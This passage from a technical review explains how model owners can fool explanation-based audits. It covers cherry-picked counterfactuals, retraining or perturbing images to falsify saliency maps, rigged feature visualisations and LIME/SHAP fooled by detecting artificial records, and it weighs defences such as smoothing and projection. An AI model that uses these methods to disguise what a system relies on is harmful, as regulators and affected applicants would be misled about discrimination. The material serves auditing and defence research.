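To test this, Hinns and colleagues varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of the counterfactual search 50 times. They ran each of these 100 set-ups twice, once allowing changes to any feature and once only to the non-sensitive ones. Each run explained the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average.

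An exhaustive search could never give this result, because every explanation the restriction allows is also available without it. But the version of DiCE in this experiment first replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, and so on, and stops at the first success. A restriction can by chance keep it from making pointless changes. The restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, so the restriction does leave some evidence in the results, but an auditor who sees a single run can't distinguish it from chance. Two other measures of quality, distance and realism, also varied a lot with the seed.

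All three measure how good the explanations are. An auditor might learn more by counting how often sex, relationship and marital status appear in them. They never appear in the 500 explanations from a restricted run, which would look odd if they appear regularly in ordinary runs.

The owner would have a good excuse, however, because people can't act on advice to change their sex. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations favouring easy changes may conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and leave people believing that the outcome was under their control.

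### Detection from the explanations alone

At the lowest level, rejected applicants pool their letters or a journalist collects them, and nobody outside the company knows how it produced them. Hinns and colleagues consider detecting manipulation at this level infeasible in almost all realistic cases.

They prove a proposition about the extreme case, in which any conceivable model and method might have produced a letter. Every explanation is then a candidate, because some conceivable model and method would produce it. To clear the owner, an auditor would have to show that no candidate ranks higher than the one disclosed, and no general procedure can do that when the criterion could be anything too. In practice, the candidates are usually finite because computers store numbers with limited precision, but there are far too many to check.

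This is probably due more to the definition than to auditors. Even if everyone knew that the criterion was distance, "earn one euro more" would be a valid explanation for some imaginable model and would outrank almost any real explanation. Nearly every honest lender would then count as cherry-picking. The term "cherry-picking" is useful only relative to a specified procedure.

A second proposition describes an exception, in which the owner says that its model belongs to a simple class and the letters may be inconsistent with that claim. Hinns and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which models of a class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Linear models with two inputs have a VC dimension of 3, so there are patterns on four points that no such model can produce.

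Their example is a rule that approves women who earn more than 50,000 and men who earn 50,000 or less. A refused woman would learn that she should earn more, and a refused man that he should earn less. A linear model gives income a single weight, so a higher income can't help one applicant and hurt another. If the lender claimed to use a linear model, these two explanations together would show that the claim was false.

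Banks have long used linear scorecards, so such claims are plausible, though Hinns and colleagues note that no law requires simple models. The exception wouldn't expose the lender from the opening section, because a linear model can approve men with incomes from 30,000 and women from 50,000 by giving every man a bonus worth 20,000 of income. A contradiction also shows only that the owner misdescribed its procedure, not that it withheld a better explanation.

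### What a fixed procedure would prevent

Because detection works poorly, Hinns and colleagues want rules about how owners produce explanations. They argue that owners should disclose every setting and seed, and how much computation they used, counted in steps because running time depends on the hardware. If a method involves chance, a policy should determine the seeds, or the owner should combine the results of many seeds. They also want regulators and industries such as banking to agree on common criteria, methods and classes of model.

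For full reproducibility, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends recording the software and hardware, and keeping separate records of the random states used for a model's initial weights, the order of its training data and any random elements of training.

Goethals et al. and Brughmans et al. also call for disclosure of the method. David Martens co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. Barocas et al., a separate group, consider such disclosure the absolute minimum.

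Fixing the criterion in advance would prevent the trick in the loan table, because the lender couldn't switch from counting changes to measuring distance after seeing the candidate counterfactuals. But the criterion would have to be precise. Barocas and colleagues point out that an extra year in a job might be equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 dollars in a competitor's. As the table shows, a difference of that size can determine whether an explanation mentions gender.

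Because a loan comes with an interest rate, the lender would still have to choose which rate the counterfactual aims at, and Barocas and colleagues note that it could pick the most profitable one. The lender also chooses its model. *X Hacking* (2024) describes deliberately searching among acceptably accurate models for one that gives the desired explanation. It demonstrates this on SHAP, using off-the-shelf software that trains many models automatically. A guided search found suitable models about three times as fast as a random search.

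A provider should also be able to influence which counterfactuals are available by choosing between models with similar accuracy. On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one type of model were also valid for another. On a breast cancer data set, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and a random forest had none, although both had similarly low error rates.

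A criterion can hide discrimination even when the lender applies it honestly. Applicant 7 in the opening section would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 more or been a man. Each of these changes one feature, so a criterion that counts changed features ranks them equally. But if incomes run from 0 to 100,000, the raise has a scaled distance of 0.05 and the change of sex has a distance of 1, so a criterion that picks the smallest distance discloses the raise. It also discloses a raise to every other woman whom the lender refuses because of her sex, since none of them is more than 20,000 short, a distance of 0.2. The lender could adopt the distance criterion years in advance, publish its code and seeds, and never send a letter that mentions sex.

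People could still discover the discrimination by comparing their letters, because men's letters would give a threshold of 30,000 and women's a threshold of 50,000. But they might not be able to prove that the counterfactuals were selectively disclosed. Also, with a dozen features, few letters would be so easy to compare.

If the lender had to send Applicant 7 every counterfactual, she would see directly that changing her sex could change the decision. Brughmans and colleagues consider this remedy but point out that the list could overwhelm her and reveal too much of the model to competitors. A summary of several counterfactuals would be shorter, but different ways of summarising might also disagree. Brughmans and colleagues prefer to let the model's owner send one or a few explanations, provided it documents how it arrived at them and submits its reasoning to a third party, which would judge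 whether it had properly considered the applicant's interests.

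## Saliency maps changed by retraining the model or altering the image

A lender that explains refusals with counterfactuals can choose among several true ones. Saliency maps offer less choice, because most methods always produce the same map from the same model and photograph. If the auditor prescribes the method, a lender that wants a different map has to change the model or the photograph. Two papers from 2019 showed that either change can produce one.

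The mortgage lender in the opening section scores photographs of houses. Suppose its model relies heavily on the cars parked in the street, which indicate how rich the neighbours are. An accurate saliency map would show the cars as bright, but the lender wants a map that shows the roof as bright and the cars as dark.

### How a gradient becomes a picture

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and the gradient has one entry for each number. If raising one number in the part of the photograph showing a parked car by 0.01 raises the score by 0.009, the gradient there is 0.9. If the same change to a number in a roof tile raises the score by only 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2.

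A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so changing them one at a time would take an extra run of the model for each. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, finds all the gradients together. It runs the model once, then works backwards from the score through the layers, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. Each pixel's brightness in the map represents the sum of the absolute values of its three gradients.

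A model that sorts pictures into categories computes one score per category, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A saliency map usually explains the winning category's score before softmax.

Plain gradient maps look noisy, so people often use variants. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as an all-black one, to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

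Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The last layer of detectors yields K grids, A¹ to Aᴷ, and each grid records where one pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives grid k a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the category's score over the cells of that grid, and computes

map = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aᵏ).

In DenseNet, a widely used network, the grids have 7 by 7 cells, so the map has only 49 values, and software stretches it to cover the photograph.

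### Retraining the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds out that an income model uses race. The developer doesn't fix the model but retrains it until its explanations no longer show the problem. To do this, they take a finished network and train it further to minimise

L = L_C + λ · L_F.

L_C is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. L_F penalizes maps that differ from what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much L_F counts. A gradient map depends on the network's weights just as the score does, so training can adjust the weights to change the map.

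The simplest version pushes every map to a fixed place. The attacker draws a target map m that equals 1 in a frame around the edge of the picture and 0 elsewhere, and sets

L_F = average over all pictures of (1/n) · Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)²,

where hⱼ is the map's value at point j and n is the number of points. After retraining, the maps highlight the frame wherever the object is. Two other versions darken the points that used to be brightest or move the map's centre of gravity away from its old position.

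A more ambitious version swaps the maps of two categories. For this, Heo and colleagues combined photographs of elephants and fire engines into single pictures. Here L_F is small if the retrained model's elephant map resembles the original model's fire engine map, and vice versa. If the swap works, the map that should explain the answer "elephant" highlights the fire engine.

They tested three networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran every version of the attack on each network, once against LRP and once against Grad-CAM, producing eight manipulated copies of each network.

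| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy of the eight copies | 70.4–72.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 71.7–73.7% |
| LRP maps moved to the frame | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| LRP maps swapped (elephant, fire engine) | 94.5%, 95.0% | 34.0%, 31.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Grad-CAM maps swapped (elephant, fire engine) | 1.0%, 70.0% | 76.0%, 87.5% | 4.0%, 0% |

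The paper reports an accuracy loss of around two points, although the worst case lost 3.1. An auditor who has never seen the original network couldn't tell such a loss from ordinary variation between models. The success rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and they think the threshold for swaps may be too strict for DenseNet121.

Maps that always highlight the frame would be of little use to our lender, because anyone who saw several would think they were broken. Swapping is closer to what the lender needs, but it worked reliably in only some of the combinations. Darkening the brightest points might be enough, since the lender mainly needs the cars to disappear from the map. Darkening succeeded on 54% to almost 100% of pictures, depending on the network and the type of map.

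Heo and colleagues also tried the attack on the Adult Income census data. LRP originally gave race and sex high importance. After they retrained the model, LRP no longer did, and the model's accuracy was essentially the same.

The new map would be accurate if retraining had changed what the network relies on. To test this, the researchers deleted parts of 10,000 pictures in order of importance and tracked how fast DenseNet121's confidence fell. When they followed the original map, confidence fell almost identically in the original and retrained networks. When they followed the new map, confidence fell more slowly than when they deleted parts at random. So the retrained network still relied on what the original map had shown.

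Manipulating one kind of saliency map sometimes changes other kinds too, depending on which kind is targeted. Retraining ResNet50 to move its LRP maps to the frame also moved 42% of its Grad-CAM maps and 81% of its gradient maps. Retraining it to change its Grad-CAM maps moved only 0.8% of the LRP maps and none of the gradient maps. An auditor who computed two kinds of map would often see them disagree, which could help expose the manipulation unless the model's owner had included both kinds in the fooling loss L_F.

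### Altering the image

The second attack leaves the model alone. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, start with a picture x and any target map hᵗ, and look for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

Here h is the map and g is the network's output. The first part is small if the altered picture's map matches the target, and the second is small if the output hasn't changed. The weight γ sets how much each part counts. The alteration must also be too small to see. The attack starts from the original picture and makes a few thousand small corrections, each in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

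This attack lets the attacker choose what the saliency map shows, whereas earlier attacks on images only scrambled it. In one example, the map contains text saying that the explanation was manipulated.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on the VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet pictures for each. The resulting maps closely resembled the target maps, which came from other, randomly chosen pictures. The classification never changed, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001. Results were similar on three other networks.

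This attack has a serious drawback for a cheating owner because it works on only one picture at a time. If the auditor brings her own photographs of houses, the lender cannot alter them, and the unmodified model produces maps that have not been manipulated. Retraining, by contrast, affects the maps of photographs that the owner has never seen.

### Curvature, and smoothing as a defence

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Similarly, pictures that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. The attack moves the picture along the surface, keeping the score the same, to a place where the gradient points in a different direction.

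How far it has to move depends on how sharply the surface bends. If a contour is a circle of radius 0.1, a walk of 0.157 covers a quarter of it and turns the steepest direction by 90 degrees. On a circle of radius 10, the same walk turns it by 0.9 degrees. For networks with smooth units, the researchers prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ |λ_max| · distance along the surface,

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby. (For a circle, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius.) The distance along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight line between two points, so two pictures that look the same can still have very different maps.

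Many networks are built from ReLU units, which make the network's output bend sharply as the input changes. A ReLU outputs 0 for a negative input and returns a positive input unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The softplus function, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)), rounds off that corner, and a smaller β makes it rounder. When the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, a ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 goes only from 0.475 to 0.525.

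One defence is for the auditor to compute the map from a copy of the network in which softplus units with β of about 1 replace the ReLUs. The original network still makes the decisions. In the experiments, this smoothing recovered the original maps for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but the researchers found that map much harder to manipulate.

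SmoothGrad, an older method, gave similar protection. It averages the gradients of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the picture, so it takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. The softplus version needs less computation, but its map describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the decisions, so a dishonest owner could dismiss an embarrassing map by saying it doesn't describe the real network.

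### An attack without access to the network

Both attacks described so far need the network's weights. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the network's predictions and explanations, and a set of other images. It also takes a single step instead of thousands.

Suppose the network labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat". The attacker finds the picture that the network most confidently labels "cat" and gets its saliency map. The attacker then faintly blends the values marked as most important on that map into the same places in the dog photograph. With a 6% blend, each affected value is 94% from the dog photograph and 6% from the cat picture.

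Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer. They measured how much the map changed as a percentage of the original map's total, so the figure can exceed 100%. For comparison, they also added plain random noise. With a 6% blend of the top tenth of the values, the results were:

| Network | Map | Change from eXIAA | Change from noise |
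|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | gradient | 61% | 52% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% |
| ViT-B16 | gradient | 75% | 41% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% |

(DeepLIFT SHAP is an approximation of SHAP for neural networks.) The network's confidence in its answer changed by about 2% on average.

On ResNet-18, eXIAA is only slightly better than noise here, and when it altered only the top 1% or 5% of the values, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more. The comparison also favours eXIAA somewhat, because the noisy images stayed closer to the originals. The results for ViT-B16 are much stronger, but even there the attacker can't choose what the new map shows. eXIAA therefore suits an outsider who wants to disrupt explanations, rather than our lender, which already has the weights and wants one particular map.

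### Why the same outputs allow different maps

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a general reason why retraining can change a model's saliency maps without changing its answers. Suppose every record has two features that are always equal, so x₁ = x₂. A model that computes f = x₁ and one that computes f = x₂ then agree on every record, so they cannot be distinguished by testing their accuracy. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which credit only x₁ in the first model and only x₂ in the second. The model f = 1000x₁ − 999x₂ also gives the same answers, and its gradient is (1000, −999).

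The records all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The data determine how fast f changes along that line but not how fast it changes away from it, because no record lies off the line. The gradient includes both rates, and an owner can set the second freely. Lakkaraju and Bastani exploited the same gap with the surrogate they built from two identical facts.

Photographs leave far more room for this. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic photographs fill only a thin region among them, called the data manifold. Anders and colleagues assume that this region is smooth and has d dimensions, while a picture has D values. They prove that for any model and any target map, some other model gives exactly the same output on all realistic data, but its map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This holds when the maps are scaled so that no single error exceeds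 1. If pictures with 3,072 values varied in only 30 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.01.

In their loan example, a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because that term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender now looks negligible by comparison.

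For images, the researchers retrained networks to give the same outputs as before but produce maps in the shape of the number 42. They used two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and one of small colour photographs, CIFAR10. The new maps had a similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One retrained network gave manipulated maps for plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so computing several related maps wouldn't have exposed it.

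Accuracy changed less in the experiments by Anders and colleagues than in those by Heo and colleagues. That may be because Anders and colleagues trained the new network to copy the old one's outputs, or because they used simpler pictures.

### Projecting the map onto the data

If the owner can manipulate only the part of the gradient that points away from the data, the auditor can remove that part. In the two-feature case, the data run in the direction (1, 1). Projecting a gradient (a, b) onto that direction gives

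((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2).

The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1000, −999) all become (½, ½). In the loan example, the honest and the manipulated weights both become 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again.

The projected map is harder to manipulate because it contains less information, and it can't show whether a model uses x₁ or x₂. If x₁ were race and x₂ a postcode that perfectly predicted race, the map would split the credit equally between them even if the model never received race as an input. Whether the model uses race or postcode has no effect on decisions for realistic records, but a court might still care which it uses.

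With real data, the auditor has to estimate the directions. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each picture's nearest neighbours in the training data and fitted a flat surface through them. In CIFAR10 the neighbours were too far apart, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and derived the directions from it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

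The projected maps of the honest and the manipulated networks looked very similar, and training networks specifically to manipulate the projected map was much less successful. But these tests used CIFAR10 pictures, which have 1,024 pixels, while the ImageNet pictures in the other experiments have about 50,000. The researchers say that the estimation takes a lot of computation and is challenging at that scale, and they leave it to future work. An auditor would also need data similar to the owner's training data, and if she got it from the owner, she would have to trust the owner again.

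### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A saliency map explains a network's output for one picture. To learn what a single unit inside the network does in general, researchers often use a feature visualisation, an artificial picture that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. A program makes it by starting with random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise the unit's response. For a unit that detects feathers, the result might be a dense pattern of feathers.

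Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder likes. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an artificial picture, and wire up a new unit that computes

A = max(0, D − k · E) + max(0, F − k · (1 − E)),

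where k is a large number. For a photograph, E = 1, the first term vanishes and A responds to feathers. During a visualisation, E = 0, the second term vanishes and the program draws a doughnut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When they used such circuits to falsify every visualisation in the last layer of the Inception-V1 network, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the units show the Mona Lisa.

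In a second trick, which needed no classifier, the researchers added components that stay inactive for all natural pictures and switch on only when visualisations cause unusually strong responses. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change.

Anyone who inspects the network's structure would notice the extra parts. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no extra parts because it retrains the existing weights. The program that draws the visualisation produces only pictures that look nothing like photographs along the way, so the owner can change the unit's response to those pictures without changing its response to others, as in the argument about the data manifold.

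The first part of the training objective shapes the network's response along the route from the usual starting noise to a target picture t, so that the gradient at every point q equals γ · (t − q) and points straight at the target. With a step size of ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ = 0.1, 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. The second part of the objective keeps the network's responses to real pictures unchanged.

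On small networks, the visualisation reproduced the target almost perfectly. It was less exact on ResNet-50, where the researchers tried to make a "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The result showed the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green colour, but not the whole scene. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

In the case most relevant to an auditor, the researchers deliberately trained a weapon detector to treat assault rifles as harmless. Normally an auditor could find the internal feature for rifles, see a rifle in its visualisation, and discover that the feature pushes the answer towards "no weapon". After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still let every assault rifle through and caught 98% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before the attack.

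Looking at real photographs exposes this attack. Bareeva and colleagues ranked test photographs by how strongly they activated the rifle feature. About 91 of the top 100 were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian came first. An auditor doesn't need the original network to notice that the photographs show rifles and the visualisation doesn't. However, Geirhos and colleagues warn that other researchers have also manipulated which real photographs rank highest.

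Feature visualisations can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the model. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary Inception-V1 processes photographs of a category with how it processes the visualisation for that category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the processing was about as different as it is for photographs of unrelated categories. They also prove that knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values barely helps to predict its values elsewhere, unless one already knows a lot about the function. They conclude that an outside auditor can't rely on feature visualisations, and recommend using them to explore ideas, not to confirm them.

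### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing has held up best as a defence against altered images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, still names stability as the remedy: a small change to the image should cause only a small change to the map. It describes SmoothGrad, a smoothing method, as a way to approximate stability.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, turn smoothing into a guarantee. They make 100 noisy copies of a picture, compute a map for each, and check whether a given pixel keeps landing among the most important K%. If it does so in clearly more than 75% of the copies, they certify it as important. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the certificate holds for every alteration of total size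 up to

0.15 · Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The researchers tested 12 methods on five networks. At the level of individual pixels, they could certify almost nothing for plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP and RISE did much better. RISE covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes. A stable map can still be uninformative. The researchers could certify many of the results for gradients from the network's last layer, but when they put four pictures side by side, those maps highlighted the right one no more often than chance.

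The guarantee covers only tiny alterations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total size of 0.10 allows a change of 0.00026 in each of the 150,528 values. The eXIAA attack with a 6% blend alters up to 15,000 values. If the two photographs differ by 0.3 at each of them, each altered value shifts by 0.018, for a total size of √15,000 · 0.018 ≈ 2.2, more than twenty times the certified limit. A certificate also doesn't help against retraining, because it would only show that the retrained network's false map is stable.

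*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) proposes a defence against manipulation by retraining. A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between the categories' scores, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 105, 103 and 101. An owner can therefore retrain the model to add the same amount to every score and make that amount depend on the edge of the picture. The Grad-CAM map then highlights the edge, while the probabilities stay the same. The defence is to explain the winning score minus the average of the others. That difference is 3 in both examples because the added amount cancels out.

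To test this, the researchers retrained four networks so that their saliency maps highlighted the edges, then measured how much each kind of map changed. Smaller changes are better. Grad-CAM++ is an existing refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Grad-CAM with score differences | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
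| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ with score differences | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Piland and colleagues claim in their abstract that the new maps "are not susceptible" to this kind of manipulation, which is too strong. Using score differences made Grad-CAM much more resistant on three networks but didn't help at all on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ was already about as resistant without them. Piland and colleagues report no attack aimed at the new map. The data-manifold argument suggests that one would work, because realistic data don't determine the gradients of score differences either.

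Some defences require an honest developer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that training a network to withstand altered images makes its maps sharper but sometimes more brittle, and that smoothing the network's internal grids during training makes the maps stable again. A cheating owner has no reason to train this way, and Heo and colleagues had already changed the maps of a network hardened against altered images by retraining it. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) addresses hidden triggers that change a model's explanations and that accuracy tests don't reveal. It proposes replacing the layers that rescale signals inside the network, so an auditor would need access to the model's internals.

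Attacks have spread to newer models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows how to manipulate explanations of models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, while their predictions stay correct.

The best evidence that smoothing also hinders manipulation by retraining is still a small experiment from 2019. Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 so that its SmoothGrad maps would highlight the frame. They succeeded, but the network lost about ten points of top-five accuracy (the share of pictures for which the right answer is among its first five guesses), compared with at most 1.6 points in their other attacks. If VGG19 is typical, an auditor who insists on smoothed maps would force a cheater to give up considerably more accuracy.

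## Attacks on LIME and SHAP, and the limits of the threefold division

Most lenders base their decisions on tables of data rather than photographs. The best-known explanation methods for such data are LIME and SHAP, which score each feature for its part in a single decision. By February 2026, the original LIME paper had 30,255 citations on Google Scholar (Noppel, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*). Researchers have found two very different ways to falsify the feature scores, and neither fits neatly into the three families of explanation.

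### How LIME and SHAP score a decision

LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, by default about 2,000 according to Noppel, for instance by adding random noise to every number. It runs each copy through the model and then fits a simple weighted sum g to the model's outputs f, by minimising

Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered copies x′. The factor π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the applicant's real record, and Ω(g) grows with the number of features that g uses. The weights in g are the explanation.

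SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a comparison record. SHAP changes the comparison record into the applicant's record one feature at a time and measures how much each change moves the output. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, so SHAP averages them over all orders.

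Take applicant 7 from the opening section, a woman who earns 45,000, and compare her with a man who earns 55,000. He gets the loan (output 1) and she doesn't (output 0). If SHAP changes his sex first, the output stays at 1, because a woman with 55,000 also gets the loan, and the drop comes when his income falls to 45,000. If it changes his income first, the output again stays at 1, and the drop comes with the change of sex. On average, each feature gets −0.5. Other men give other scores:

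| Income of the man she is compared with | His decision | Score of sex | Score of income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | approve | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 35,000 | approve | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 28,000 | refuse | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, but each feature's share depends on the comparison record. SHAP therefore normally averages over many comparison records, which researchers call the background. With many features, trying every order takes too long, so Kernel SHAP, a common version, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does.

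LIME and SHAP both run the model on records of people who don't exist. During a SHAP calculation, a record might combine the applicant's age of 22 with another person's 30 years in the same job.

### A model that treats artificial records differently

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this two years before their attack on counterfactuals. Their owner combines three programs: a discriminatory model f, an innocent model ψ, and a detector that tells real records from artificial ones. The combined model is

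e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure how ψ behaves. The attack works because real data don't determine what a model does on other inputs, which also lets an owner change saliency maps.

To build the detector, the researchers altered every training record the way LIME or SHAP would. They labelled the originals as real and the altered copies as artificial, and trained a random forest to separate them. LIME's altered copies are easy to separate from the originals. When the researchers compressed the Florida court records and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions and plotted them, the two groups were visibly different.

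The attack was tested on three data sets with deliberately extreme models. On the court records, f rated every African-American defendant as high-risk and everybody else as low-risk. The innocent model used one or two made-up features unrelated to race or, for German Credit, loan payments relative to income. The attack succeeded on a record if the sensitive feature no longer ranked first by score.

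| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,172 | 1,994 | 1,000 |
| Only feature that f used | race | race | sex |
| Success against LIME, one innocent feature | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Success against SHAP, one innocent feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Success against SHAP, two innocent features | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Real records with the same output as f, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
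| Real records with the same output as f, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack is close to perfect against LIME. For one defendant, it changed race's score from −0.42 to 0 and shifted the whole 0.42 to a made-up feature. Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations didn't flag the sensitive feature as important for any test record, but their SHAP results contradict this.

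The last row of the table shows a bigger problem for the owner. On Communities and Crime, the attack on SHAP changed the output for a quarter of the real communities. If the made-up feature works like a coin toss, ψ gives the same output as f half the time. So ψ must have produced the output for about half of the real communities, which means the owner hid the discrimination partly by discriminating less.

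The attack worked less well on SHAP because SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for a record and the average output for the background data. A defendant's own record is real, so race determines its output. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP tends to spread the difference over several features when no single one accounts for it. LIME only needs a weighted sum that fits the altered copies well overall, and ψ determines the output for nearly all of those. SHAP's artificial records are probably also harder to detect, because they keep some of the person's real values, whereas LIME's noise changes every number.

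The researchers also varied the detector's quality, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector's score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race entirely.

Models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too. Running both methods could therefore catch an owner who had targeted only one, but the owner could presumably train the detector on both kinds of artificial record.

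Baniecki and Biecek list five defences against this attack. Four make the artificial records more realistic, so that a detector has more difficulty telling them from real ones, and the fifth discards records that look abnormal. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence, and Noppel describes a variant of LIME that gets its altered inputs from a generative model trained on the same data as the model being explained.

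Noppel's reason for the change is that unrealistic inputs can distort the explanations even of models that were not built to deceive. LIME explains a photograph by blanking out patches of it. When the patches were black, a model that labelled portraits predicted black hair far too often.

In these experiments, simply comparing the models' outputs for real African-American defendants with those for everybody else would have revealed the discrimination at once, whatever LIME showed.

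### Comparison records chosen to shift the blame

In the second attack, the auditor has already made that check and found a gap. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex, and that the gap comes from legitimate features that happen to differ between men and women.

Such a reply can be true. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) simulated hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. Hiring depended only on height and muscle mass, and 73% of the men but 11% of the women got the job.

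To test the company's claim, the auditor can use SHAP to divide the gap among the features. She compares women with men, and the average scores add up to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. For our lender, the formula for the score of sex is short:

score of sex = −½ · (share of women earning 30,000–50,000) − ½ · (share of men earning 30,000–50,000).

Sex changes the decision only in that range. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 for both sexes, each share is 0.2 and the score is −0.2. This accounts for the entire gap between the 50% and 70% approval rates, and income gets a score of zero.

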